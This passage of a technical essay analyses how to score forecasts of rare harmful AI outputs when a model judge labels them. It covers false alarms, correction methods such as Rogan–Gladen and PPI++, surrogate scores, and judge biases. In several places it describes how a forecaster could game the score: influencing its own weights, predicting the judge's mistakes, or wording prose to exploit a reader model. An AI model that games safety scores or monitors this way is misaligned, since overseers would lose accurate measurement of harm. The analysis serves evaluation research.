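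The most useful number for comparing two systems is the ratio of harm weights at which the result changes. A statement such as "A is better if a severe harm counts for more than four mild ones" lets readers apply their own values and prevents the evaluator from choosing a convenient ratio after seeing the results. Forecasters can be compared the same way. In the example with insults and poison recipes, forecaster A has the lower log regret as long as a recipe counts for less than 1,000 insults.

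With more than two categories, there is no single ratio to report, so the evaluator should publish the rates or regrets for each category and test a wide range of weights, including ratios of 100 or 1,000 where the worst harms are deadly. If one forecaster does better in every category, it also does better overall under any set of positive weights.

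## When the judge makes mistakes and harm is rare

Every score so far requires the evaluator to know which outputs are harmful. An evaluator with a million outputs to label usually uses a judge, which either flags an output as harmful or passes it as harmless. When harm is rare, even a very accurate judge can produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

### What the flags measure

A judge's sensitivity *s* is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity *c* is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. The false-positive rate, 1 − *c*, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If the harm rate is *p*, the judge flags a share

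*f* = *s* *p* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)

of all outputs. The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms.

Suppose the harm rate is 1 in 10,000 and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99. (Numbers in this section without a named source are illustrations.) A million outputs then divide up as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
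| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags about 1.01% of outputs, and only 1 in 112 of those flags is correct. This is because it wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, and there are 9,999 harmless outputs for every harmful one.

If the evaluator scores a forecaster on the judge's flags, the event being forecast is "the judge flags this output". The best report under any strictly proper rule is then the flag rate, 1.01%, about 100 times the harm rate. A forecaster who reports the true harm rate has a log regret of 0.037 nats per output. When the labels are correct, a forecaster who understates the harm rate by a factor of 100 has one hundredth of that regret.

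The flag rate also changes little when the rate of harmful outputs changes. It would fall from 1.01% to 1.00% if the target model stopped producing harmful outputs, and rise to 1.09% if harmful outputs became ten times as common.

Much smaller error rates still matter when an evaluator draws many answers to one prompt. With 10,000 answers per request, as in the tests by Angell and colleagues, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests whose answers were all harmless. Their judge must have done better on Olmo-3-7B's answers, since only 17.9% of requests to that model had a flagged answer. If the false-positive rate was the same for every request, it was at most about 1 in 50,000 for that model.

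### Subtracting the false alarms

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the harm rate:

*p* = (*f* − (1 − *c*)) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, the correction gives (0.010089 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.0001, the true rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to model judges. They estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of outputs labeled by both people and the judge. Their confidence interval accounts for sampling error in both that set and the test set. In their main simulation, the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. Intervals based on the judge's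 raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two chatbots' answers. The corrected intervals for six chatbots' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide. Intervals that wide are useful for a win rate near one half, but their width is about 2,000 times a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. The simulated accuracies went from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, so they included no rate between 0 and 0.05.

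The correction strains at low harm rates because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the example, the flag rate is 0.010089 and the false-positive rate is 0.01, and the whole estimate depends on the small difference between them. If the evaluator believes that the specificity is 0.991 instead of 0.990, the estimate becomes

(0.010089 − 0.009) / 0.891 ≈ 0.0012,

or 12 times the true rate. If the evaluator believes that it is 0.989, the estimate is −0.001. An error of 0.001 in specificity therefore shifts the result by about 11 times the true harm rate. Sensitivity matters much less, since using 0.8 instead of 0.9 raises the estimate by only 13%.

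An evaluator would need an enormous number of labels to know the specificity well enough. With *m* harmless outputs that people have labeled, the standard error of the false-positive rate is √(0.01 × 0.99/*m*). Bringing this down to 1 in 100,000 takes

*m* = 0.0099 / 0.00001² ≈ 100 million

harmless outputs, and the harm rate would still have a standard error of 11%. With a more realistic 1,000 harmless outputs, the standard error is about 35 times the harm rate, and nearly half of all estimates are negative.

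People could instead label a random sample of outputs and count the harmful ones. A sample of one million would contain about 100 harmful outputs, which is enough to estimate the harm rate with a standard error of about 10% of that rate. The correction therefore needs about 100 times as many human labels as the direct count it is supposed to replace.

Lee and colleagues give a general condition under which the corrected judge has lower variance than a human count with the same number of human labels. The judge's advantage is greatest when the true rate is near one half. By their formula, the corrected estimate in the example has 125 times the variance of the human count, even with unlimited outputs for the judge to label. To break even at this harm rate and sensitivity, the judge would need a false-positive rate of about 7 in 100,000, which is below the harm rate. None of the seven judges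 they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

One advantage of the correction for rare harms is that the calibration set can contain a much larger share of harmful outputs than the test set. The evaluator needs this larger share to measure the judge's sensitivity. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased under such a shift if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. That condition is difficult to meet for harm. The harmless outputs in a calibration set are often near misses, such as refusals that discuss the dangerous topic, and a judge may flag 1% of those but only 0.1% of ordinary answers. The evaluator would then subtract ten times the actual rate of false alarms and get a negative estimate of the harm rate.

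### Weak judges and shared calibration

The denominator of the correction, *s* + *c* − 1, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags contain no information. When J is low, dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator, so the standard error grows roughly as 1/J. Fiedler (2026) studies this case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, and also warns against using a judge's error rates measured on one model's answers to correct another model's results.

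His main example compares two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct one. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. In biology, Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

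| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen's answers only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates made the wrong answer more extreme. Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++, a prediction-powered method, got the direction right but overstated the lead. The models' accuracies in Fiedler's case study ranged from about 31% to 77%, so the study includes no rates close to those of rare harms.

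Comparisons of harm rates are even more sensitive to shared calibration. If the judge's specificity is 0.990 on one target model's outputs and 0.991 on another's, a shared correction creates a false difference of 11 times the harm rate. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, but for rare harms those numbers can be falsely reassuring. The judge in the example above has a J of 0.89, higher than any in Fiedler's study, but its correction is still unusable.

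J counts sensitivity and specificity equally, but specificity matters far more when harm is rare. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9999 has a J of only 0.5, yet a third of its flags would be right, and its corrected estimate would have 5 times the variance of a human count instead of 125 times. The evaluator should therefore compare the false-positive rate with the expected harm rate, as well as checking J.

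### Prediction-powered estimates

Prediction-powered inference starts from a human count and uses the judge to adjust it. People label a random sample of outputs, the judge labels that sample and a much larger set, and the estimate is

harm rate in the human labels + λ × (flag rate in the large set − flag rate in the sample).

If the sample happened to contain unusually many outputs that the judge flags, the second term lowers the estimate. The original method sets λ to 1, and the refined version, PPI++, chooses λ to minimize the variance. According to Fiedler, the best λ is approximately *p*(1 − *p*)J / (*f*(1 − *f*)) when the large set is very large. In the example this is 0.009, so the judge has almost no effect on the PPI++ estimate.

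That is sensible because nearly all variation in the flag rate comes from false alarms. The table compares each estimate's variance with that of a plain human count, assuming the same number of human labels on a random sample and unlimited judge labels.

| Estimate | Variance relative to a human count |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 125 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 99 |
| PPI++ | 0.992 |

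PPI++ is safe here, but it saves less than 1% of the human labels because the judge's labels correlate weakly with the human ones. The squared correlation is J²*p*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *f*)), or about 0.008, which is the largest share of the variance that PPI++ can remove. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, note that two other leading methods have the same variance as PPI++ in large samples, so switching to either would not help.

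The human-labeled sample also has to resemble the large set. Suppose an evaluator fills half of the sample with harmful outputs to get enough examples. The judge would flag 45.5% of that sample, and the original method would estimate the harm rate as 0.5 + 0.0101 − 0.455, or 5.5%, which is 550 times the true rate. Lee and colleagues found this kind of bias in a milder simulation, with a test accuracy of 50% and calibration accuracies between 25% and 75%.

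### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

Shen and colleagues try to get more information from the judge's labels by restricting the estimates of its sensitivity and false-positive rate to set intervals. Within those limits, their method, constrained maximum likelihood estimation, finds the harm rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that together make the observed human and judge labels most probable. By default, the method uses 75% credible intervals computed from the human-labeled sample.

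Shen and colleagues' formula implies that, with 100 judge labels for every human one, knowing both error rates exactly would lower the variance in the example by 44%, compared with under 1% for PPI++. But if the evaluator fixes the rates at wrong values, the estimate has a bias that more data does not remove. Shen and colleagues prove that, for small errors, the ratio of the bias from an error in sensitivity to the bias from an equal error in the false-positive rate is *p*/(1 − *p*). At a harm rate *p* of 1 in 10,000, the error in the false-positive rate therefore causes 9,999 times as much bias.

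On SafeRLHF, a collection of model outputs with human safety labels, the method's mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of the best existing methods. The outputs came from Alpaca-7B, and Llama-3.3-70B was the judge. A version that first grouped outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the error by over 30% when human labels were scarce. On a set of toxic comments, where the aim was to estimate a classifier's error rate, the two versions reduced the error by up to 9% and 23%, respectively.

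The lowest failure rate that Shen and colleagues simulated was 1%, and their method did badly there. Even with a judge that had 99% sensitivity and specificity, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, the mean squared error was 0.006, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly 8 percentage points. Counting failures among the 100 human labels would give a typical error of about 1 point. Shen and colleagues mention that severe class imbalance can leave too few examples of the rarer class to determine the judge's error rates. At a failure rate of 2%, the method did somewhat better than a simple count would.

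At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 100 human-labeled outputs will almost certainly contain no harmful ones. The 75% interval for sensitivity is then 12.5% to 87.5% for any judge, and it excludes the true value of 90%. If the judge flags one of the 100 harmless outputs, the interval for the false-positive rate is about 0.6% to 3.5%, and its width is about 300 times the harm rate. None of the three 2026 papers reports a test of its method at a harm rate below 1%, except for Lee and colleagues' simulation with a rate of zero, so the case against using these methods for very rare harms is based on the formulas.

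### Correcting the score instead of the rate

An evaluator can also build the correction into the scoring rule. Let S(*q*, 1) and S(*q*, 0) again be the penalties for a forecast *q* when the output is harmful and when it is harmless. The evaluator sees only the judge's label, so it needs one penalty for a flag, T(flag), and another for a pass, T(pass). These should average to the ordinary penalty whatever the truth is:

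*s* T(flag) + (1 − *s*) T(pass) = S(*q*, 1)
(1 − *c*) T(flag) + *c* T(pass) = S(*q*, 0).

The first line averages over what the judge does with a harmful output, and the second over what it does with a harmless one. The solution is

T(flag) = (*c* S(*q*, 1) − (1 − *s*) S(*q*, 0)) / J
T(pass) = (*s* S(*q*, 0) − (1 − *c*) S(*q*, 1)) / J.

The corrected penalty has the same expected value as the ordinary one for every forecast, so it is proper whenever S is. Liu and Chen call such scores surrogate scoring rules and show that they preserve strict propriety in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (2018). The idea comes from research on training classifiers with noisy labels, where the training loss is corrected for label errors. The method fails only when J is zero, because the judge's label is then independent of the truth.

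In the example, an honest forecaster who states 1 in 10,000 receives a log penalty of 10.2 for each flag and −0.103 for each pass. The roughly 10,000 false alarms per million outputs add large penalties, but the negative penalties on passes almost exactly cancel them. The average penalty is 0.00102 per output, the same as with perfect labels.

The cancellation makes the score very noisy. The gap between the two penalties is (S(*q*, 1) − S(*q*, 0))/J, so the variance of the corrected score is

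*f*(1 − *f*) / (J² *p*(1 − *p*)) ≈ 126

times that of the ordinary score. This factor is the same for every forecast and every scoring rule, and it is one divided by the squared correlation that limited PPI++. It also applies to the difference between two forecasters. If one states the true rate and the other understates it tenfold, perfect labels would need about 110,000 outputs to put the first ahead by two standard errors, and the judge's labels need about 14 million. The judge can label them without human help, so this may be affordable, but only if the evaluator knows the error rates.

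If the evaluator adjusts the score using the wrong error rates, the forecaster's best report is the harm rate that the Rogan–Gladen correction gives with those rates. If the true specificity is 0.990 but the evaluator believes it is 0.991, the score rewards a forecast 12 times too high. If the evaluator believes it is 0.989, the correction gives a negative harm rate, and the expected log penalty falls without limit as the forecast approaches zero.

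The Replication Markets project, which forecasts whether research findings hold up, faced the same difficulty. It estimates the error rates from all participants' predictions across many questions (*Replication Markets*, 2020). According to *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), these estimates approach the true rates, under certain assumptions, as the numbers of participants and questions grow. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the estimates would have to be accurate to about 1 in 100,000 for the correction to be useful.

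The error rates also have to be constant across prompts. If the judge raises more false alarms on chemistry prompts than on cooking prompts, a forecaster who sees the prompt can improve its score by predicting those false alarms.

### People check the flags

The judge is much more useful for choosing which outputs people should read. In the example, people check all of the roughly 10,100 flags from a million outputs and find the 90 real harms. Among 10,100 outputs chosen at random, they would find one on average. False alarms take time to check but no longer distort the result, so nobody needs to know the judge's specificity.

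The 90 confirmed harms give a lower bound on the harm rate. Allowing for chance, the 95% interval for the number of harmful outputs that the judge catches per million is about 72 to 111. An evaluator who scored forecasters only on the confirmed harms would reward a forecast of 9 in 100,000, which is 10% too low instead of 100 times too high. But the evaluator would not know the error was this small, because the confirmed flags contain no information about the harms the judge missed.

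People therefore also check a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed. About 990,000 outputs passed, and 10 of them are missed harms, so a sample of 10,000 will contain none about 90% of the time. If people find none, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of missed harm is below about 3 in 10,000. The judge could still have missed up to about 300 harms per million outputs, which would bring the total to about 390 and the judge's sensitivity down to 23%.

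This sample can rule out a very poor judge. If the judge caught only a tenth of all harms, it would have missed 810 and caught 90, and people would find about 8 of the missed harms in a sample of 10,000. But the sample can't distinguish 10 missed harms from none or from 100. To find even four of the 10, people would have to check about 400,000 outputs.

Combining the two samples gives an unbiased estimate of the harm rate if each harm in the second sample counts 99 times, since people checked only 1 in 99 of the passed outputs. As with importance sampling, this weight corrects for a known difference in how the evaluator chose the outputs, so a score based on the estimate remains proper. The estimate is usually 90 per million, but it jumps to 189 if the second sample contains a single harm. Its standard error is about 33% of the true rate, compared with about 70% if people checked the same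 total number of outputs at random.

The large weight also magnifies human mistakes. Suppose reviewers wrongly call 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs harmful. This adds 10 false harms to the 90 real ones among the flagged outputs. It also adds about 10 to the second sample, but each of those counts 99 times, so the evaluator would report nearly 1,000 nonexistent missed harms per million outputs. Several people should therefore review every apparent harm in the second sample, which takes little work because there are so few.

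The second sample works better if people check a larger share of the outputs where missed harms are most likely. Many judges can give a confidence score along with the label. Suppose the 50,000 most suspicious of the passed outputs contain 8 of the 10 missed harms. If people check 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the other 940,000, both chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one missed harm rises from 10% to about 57%. Each harm found in the suspicious group then counts as 10, and each found in the rest counts as 188. The estimate stays unbiased even if the confidence score is poor, because every output still has a known chance of selection.

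Checking every flag becomes impractical when harm is much rarer. At a harm rate of 1 in a million, people would have to read about 11,000 flags for each real harm they found. A second judge can filter the flags first. In the original example, a second judge with the same error rates as the first, making its mistakes independently, would reduce the 10,089 flags to about 181, of which 81 would be real. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because two models may well misread the same outputs. The second judge would also reject 9 real harms, but people could find one or two of them by checking 2,000 of the roughly 9,900 flags it rejected.

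## What a forecaster learns when a model keeps the score

When a judge labels the outputs, a proper score rewards a forecaster for predicting the probability that the judge flags an output rather than the probability that the output is harmful. The previous section calculated the difference from the judge's average error rates, but the judge's mistakes can also follow patterns. If the judge flags confident answers more often than hesitant ones, a forecaster can learn this pattern, and the score will reward the forecaster for using it.

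The flag probability equals the harm rate if the judge makes no mistakes, or if its false alarms exactly balance its misses. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and a sensitivity of 0.9, the judge misses one harm in every 100,000 outputs, so it would also have to raise one false alarm per 100,000. The balance would also have to hold within every group of prompts that the forecaster can tell apart. If all the false alarms were on chemistry questions and all the misses were in fiction, the overall flag rate would be right, but the best report would be too high for chemistry and too low for fiction.

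A forecaster trained on a judge model's labels learns to predict those labels, including the judge's mistakes. More labels improve its predictions of the judge, but once it has learned the mistakes, they don't bring its forecasts closer to the true harm rate.

### Three jobs for a model

Besides labeling outputs, a model may compute relevance weights or read a forecast written in prose. Propriety requires something different in each case.

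| The model's job | The score is proper if | What happens if the model is inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling outputs | the labels don't depend on the forecast (it is then proper for the labels) | The best report predicts the labels, mistakes included |
| Computing relevance weights | the evaluator fixes the model beforehand and it never sees the forecast | Honest reports are still best, but the score emphasizes the wrong outputs |
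| Reading a prose forecast | the model reads the words as the forecaster means them | The best wording is whatever the model reads as the forecaster's belief |

A poor weighting model does surprisingly little damage to honesty. The censored likelihood score is proper for any fixed weights, so if the model gives zero weight to poison recipes disguised as fiction, the score ignores those recipes but doesn't reward anyone for misreporting the rest. (Multiplying the ordinary penalty by the weight is still improper, however accurate the weighting model is.)

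The model must not see the forecast, because the forecaster could then influence its own weights. Suppose the evaluator wants to concentrate on prompts that the forecaster considers risky, and the model sets each prompt's weight equal to the stated harm rate *q*. The expected Brier penalty becomes

*q* × ((*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the true rate. This is zero at *q* = 0 and positive everywhere else, so the forecaster does best by saying that harm never happens.

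#### Retraining the weighting model

Influence can also be delayed. Real harmful outputs are scarce, so an evaluator might retrain the weighting model between rounds of forecasting on harmful texts sampled from the forecaster. Suppose the forecaster answers a separate yes/no question about each kind of harm, and the model sets the weight of each question, starting at 1. One kind has a true rate of 1 in 10,000. (This and the other worked numbers without a named source are illustrations.)

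An honest forecaster expects a log penalty of about 10.2 nats on that question per round of 10,000 outputs. A forecaster who understates the rate by a factor of 100 expects a penalty 3.6 nats higher in the first round. But it writes almost no examples of that harm, so the retrained model may give the question a weight of zero. If it does, the forecaster avoids the 10.2-nat penalty in every later round. Its expected total penalty is then lower than the honest forecaster's after two rounds, even though the score is proper within each round.

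This matters most when a developer trains one forecaster to lower its total penalty over many rounds. If several forecasters are scored with the same question weights, lowering a weight reduces the penalty for all of them, so a forecaster improves relative to the others only by lowering the weight of questions they answer better than it does.

The evaluator can avoid the problem by freezing the weighting model while the scores count, or by retraining it only on data that the forecaster can't affect, such as examples chosen by people. A retrained model should apply only to new outputs, because using it to rescore the outputs it was trained on would make the weights depend on the outcomes.

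### Fluency comes back through the judge

Coarsening means scoring labels instead of texts, so a forecaster gets no credit for predicting wording. This works only if the labels don't depend on the wording.

Suppose the target model answers half of all prompts confidently and the other half with hedges, and that the harm rate is 1 in 10,000 for both. The judge wrongly flags 2% of the confident answers and 0.2% of the hedged ones. Forecaster C states the average, 1.1%, for every prompt. Forecaster D can tell which prompts will get confident answers, and states 2% or 0.2% accordingly. Leaving out the few real harms, D's average log penalty is lower by

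½ × (0.02 ln(0.02/0.011) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.989)) + ½ × (0.002 ln(0.002/0.011) + 0.998 ln(0.998/0.989)) ≈ 0.0043 nats.

D knows no more about harm than C does. Another forecaster states one flag rate for all prompts and knows the judge's error rates, but understates the harm rate by a factor of 100. With the judge's sensitivity at 0.9, the stated flag rate is too low by about 0.00009. For a small error, the log regret is roughly the square of the error divided by 2*f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the flag rate, which gives about 0.0000004 nats. Predicting the tone of the answers therefore improves the expected log score by over 10,000 times as much as correcting a hundredfold error about harm.

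### How far wording moves a judge

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured how irrelevant features change the verdicts of 18 judges. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. To test for biases of style, they had a model rewrite each pair to remove a feature, such as an assertive tone, from the better answer and add it to the worse one. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept only those in which it still preferred the better answer. They then measured the share of each judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong.

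| Judge | Length | Assertiveness | All biases tested | Accuracy on original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 6% | 10% | 84% |
| o4-mini | 31% | 10% | 12% | 84% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 6% | 11% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38% | 21% | 23% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 18% | 22% | 76% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51% | 68% | 42% | 66% |

The Skywork and RM-RB2 judges were equally accurate on the original pairs, but RM-RB2 changed its correct verdicts twice as often when the wording changed. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a judge's accuracy on ordinary cases how much wording will affect its verdicts.

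Some of these changes are noise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, and a cue that favors the worse answer doesn't explain the 291 switches to the right answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's counts were 1,087 and 118, which is much clearer evidence of bias. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The benchmark also tests preferences, not harm labels. The same cues could plausibly affect harm labels, since many harm judges rate how detailed and useful an answer is, and a long, assertive answer can look more useful than it is. But these percentages don't measure how often this produces false alarms.

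#### Favoring relatives

Zhou and colleagues did not test whether a judge favors its own answers (self-preference) or answers from its model family (family bias). *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) studies family bias along with position and length bias. It treats each as a calibration error within a group of answer pairs. For example, when only the first answer in a pair comes from the judge's family, the judge's confidence in that answer may average 70%, while people prefer it only 60% of the time.

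The paper's method, CaLLM, learns a correction from pairs that people have labeled. It uses the judge's stated confidence and a numerical representation of the two answers to find groups with such errors, then adjusts the confidence to reduce them all at once. With the open model Muse-Glimmer-30B as judge, the median reduction in the worst group error was about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family. The best figures for rival methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. The position and length results cover five datasets, and the family results cover the four that record which model wrote each answer. Adding labels for which pairs belonged to each group lowered the errors further.

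This is good evidence that evaluators can reduce known biases, but a corrected judge may still be useless for rare harm. A calibration error of one percentage point would be small for these datasets, but it is 100 times a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. The method's guarantee is also weaker for rare groups. Even when the evaluator names the group, the formula gives a bound about ten times looser for a group 100 times rarer, at the same level of confidence. If the evaluator doesn't name the group, the guarantee covers only errors that the representation captures. One of the datasets consists of safety-related prompts, but even there the judge had to pick the more helpful answer, not the safer one.

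#### Harmful answers and useless ones

A harm judge also has to separate dangerous answers from those that merely look dangerous. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, count an answer as harmful only if it contains something unsafe that addresses the request and would actually help. For each harmful request they collected four harmful answers and eight others:

- three safe answers: a refusal, a warning and a suggestion to do something else
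- three harmful answers to unrelated requests
- two useless answers, one that repeats the request and one that agrees to help and then stops.

A method gets half credit for a request if it rates all four harmful answers above all the safe ones, and full credit if it also rates them above the irrelevant and useless ones. The test is demanding because one badly rated answer out of twelve can lose the credit for a request.

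Four GPT-4o judges with different instructions scored between 0.51 and 0.75 out of 1, and six specialized classifiers scored between 0.11 and 0.61. The GPT-4o judges nearly always rated harmful answers above safe ones, but they rated useless answers too highly. One gave empty promises of help an average rating of 0.96 out of 1, although it was instructed to treat them as safe. Another, which rates answers from 1 to 5, gave an average of 4.7 to answers that repeated the request but only 4.0 to a group of harmful answers that began with a refusal and then complied.

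ROUGE-1 recall, an old measure that counts how many words of a reference answer appear in the output, scored highest, at 0.82. That doesn't make it a good judge of harm, because it needs a harmful reference answer for every request. Adding words to an output can also raise recall but never lower it, which helps the measure rank full answers above one-line refusals. Yang and colleagues got better results by writing all three criteria into a judge model's instructions and fine-tuning that model on 300 examples.

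A judge's labeling mistakes change what a forecaster learns. If the judge flags empty promises of help as harmful, a forecaster can score well by predicting how often the target model begins with "Sure". A judge can also miss real harm. The classifier LlamaGuard gave an average rating of only 0.08 to harmful content presented as a negative example for educational purposes, so a forecaster trained on its labels would learn that such answers are almost harmless.

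### Scoring a forecast written in prose

A forecaster may know things that are hard to state as a list of probabilities, such as which ingredients a model tends to name and which steps it leaves out. Textual scoring rules can score a forecast written in prose while keeping some of a proper score's incentive for honest reporting.

*ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) scores students' written reviews of each other's homework. A language model first summarizes the instructor's reviews of an assignment as a list of points, such as "the base case is correct". It then records whether each instructor review agrees with each point, and the frequency of agreement becomes that point's prior. The model reads the student's review and marks every point as "agree", "disagree" or "not mentioned". An ordinary proper scoring rule then scores these marks against the instructor's review of the same homework,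 treating "not mentioned" as a forecast equal to the prior.

For harm, the points could be features of an output, such as "names a household chemical", and the target model's actual output would replace the instructor's review.

#### Where the guarantee comes from

If the language model reads every text perfectly, the textual rule is proper because the numerical rule is. This proof assumes that the forecaster either knows the truth about a point or knows only the prior. Wu and Hartline also prove a weaker result that doesn't require accurate reading. Whatever it writes, a forecaster with no information about the case can't expect a better score than it would get by saying "I don't know". The model will turn its text into some fixed set of marks, and under a proper rule no fixed set has a better expected score than the prior. By contrast, when Wu and Hartline asked GPT directly to compare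 a student's review with the instructor's, they could manipulate the review to get a higher grade.

The second result prevents empty but impressive writing from earning credit. It doesn't stop a forecaster who has some information from exaggerating it.

*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) states a condition between these two: the rule stays proper if the model reads the truth perfectly and misreads the forecast less than half the time. As worded, this seems too weak. Suppose the prior is one half, and the model reads "agree" as "disagree" 40% of the time and "I don't know" as "agree" 40% of the time. The penalty is 0 for a correct mark, 0.5 for "not mentioned" and 1 for a wrong mark. A forecaster who knows that a point is true expects a penalty of 0.4 if it says so, but only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it says "I don't know". Honesty would be best in this example if the model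 only swapped "agree" and "disagree", but not in general. When the prior is close to zero, a forecaster who knows that a point is false can do better by saying "I don't know" than by risking a swap.

#### Problems with rare harms

The assumption that a forecaster either knows the truth or knows only the prior fits sampled outputs badly, because nobody can know in advance which output will be harmful. It is reasonable for homework that a student has read. Under the V-shaped rule, which both papers use, all that matters about a report is whether it is above, below or equal to the prior. If the prior is 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who puts the probability of harm at 1 in 1,000 and one who puts it at 99% both do best by reporting that the harm will occur.

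The prior is also hard to estimate. In the homework data, each assignment had only six to eight instructor reviews, so the lowest frequency above zero was about 1 in 8. An evaluator would need many thousands of outputs to estimate a prior of 1 in 10,000.

An evaluator can instead have the model convert the prose into probabilities and apply the log score. The forecaster then has a reason to learn which probability the model assigns to each phrase. Suppose the model converts "extremely unlikely" to 1% and "practically impossible" to 0.01%. If the forecaster believes that the harm rate is 1 in 10,000, its expected score is 0.0095 nats per output worse with "extremely unlikely" than with "practically impossible". It should therefore write "practically impossible", even if that would mislead a human reader. It is simpler to ask for the rate in digits and use prose only to describe the content.

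#### Fitting the rule to human scores

A proper rule can still emphasize points that people consider trivial. Lu and colleagues therefore chose the rule from a family of proper rules whose scores came closest to instructors' scores. The fitted rule can give a large weight to an algorithm's correctness and almost none to tidy presentation. On reviews that instructors had graded from 0 to 10, its mean squared error was 1.7, compared with 3.7 for always giving the average grade and 9.5 for the better of two unfitted textual rules. Its correlation with the instructors' scores was 0.72, compared with 0.29 for that unfitted rule.

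The rule was also fitted to scores from a language model. If this reading of the method is accurate, the fitted rule is still proper, because the fitting can select only proper rules. But the model's scores determine which points the rule emphasizes. As with relevance weights, a poor model distorts that emphasis without changing the forecaster's incentive to report honestly.

#### Comparing prose with a reference

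*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies scores that measure how much information a text shares with a reference text. In the most robust version, a language model checks whether the text supports each statement in the reference for its own task, then does the same with a reference from an unrelated task. The score is the difference between the two results, so generic remarks that would fit either reference cancel out.

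Rewriting a text without new information can't increase the information it shares with the reference. If the score is always within ε of the true shared information, such rewriting can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. The ε limit must hold for manipulated texts as well as ordinary ones, which is hard to guarantee, so the researchers tested the scores on reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Language-model judges agreed best with human ratings but could be manipulated, while the shared-information scores were much harder to manipulate. These scores could help grade a description of harmful content, but they don't replace a proper score for the harm rate.

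### Harms that no model recognizes

If the judge never detects some kind of harm, the score penalizes forecasters who expect it. Suppose the target model produces this harm once in 10,000 outputs. A forecaster who states the true rate is penalized about 0.0001 nats per output, or 1 nat per 10,000 outputs. Stating a rate of zero brings no penalty, although with correct labels the penalty would be infinite the first time the harm occurred.

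The risk is greater when the target model, the forecaster and the judge are related. If a developer trained all three on the same examples of dangerous requests, the target model could produce a kind of harmful output missing from those examples, the forecaster could give it a low probability and the judge could fail to flag it. The forecaster would then receive an excellent score even though the harmful output occurred.

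None of the studies above measured how often related models miss the same harm. Family bias is only indirect evidence of this, because it concerns which of two answers a judge prefers. But Zhou and colleagues' benchmark shows how easily a shared weakness can go unnoticed. They discarded rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer preferred the better answer, since the rewriting might have changed the answers' quality. This would also remove pairs in which the added feature had misled Gemini, so the benchmark may understate biases that other judges share with it.

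Comparing two judges doesn't solve the problem either. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times, and an evaluator could estimate missed harms this way. Suppose there are 100 harmful outputs, of which 10 take a form that neither judge recognizes. Each judge independently catches 90% of the other 90, or 81, and about 73 are caught by both. The estimated total is 81 × 81 / 73, or about 90. This estimate includes the harms that the judges missed by chance but omits the 10 that neither can recognize.

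### Checks to run before trusting the score

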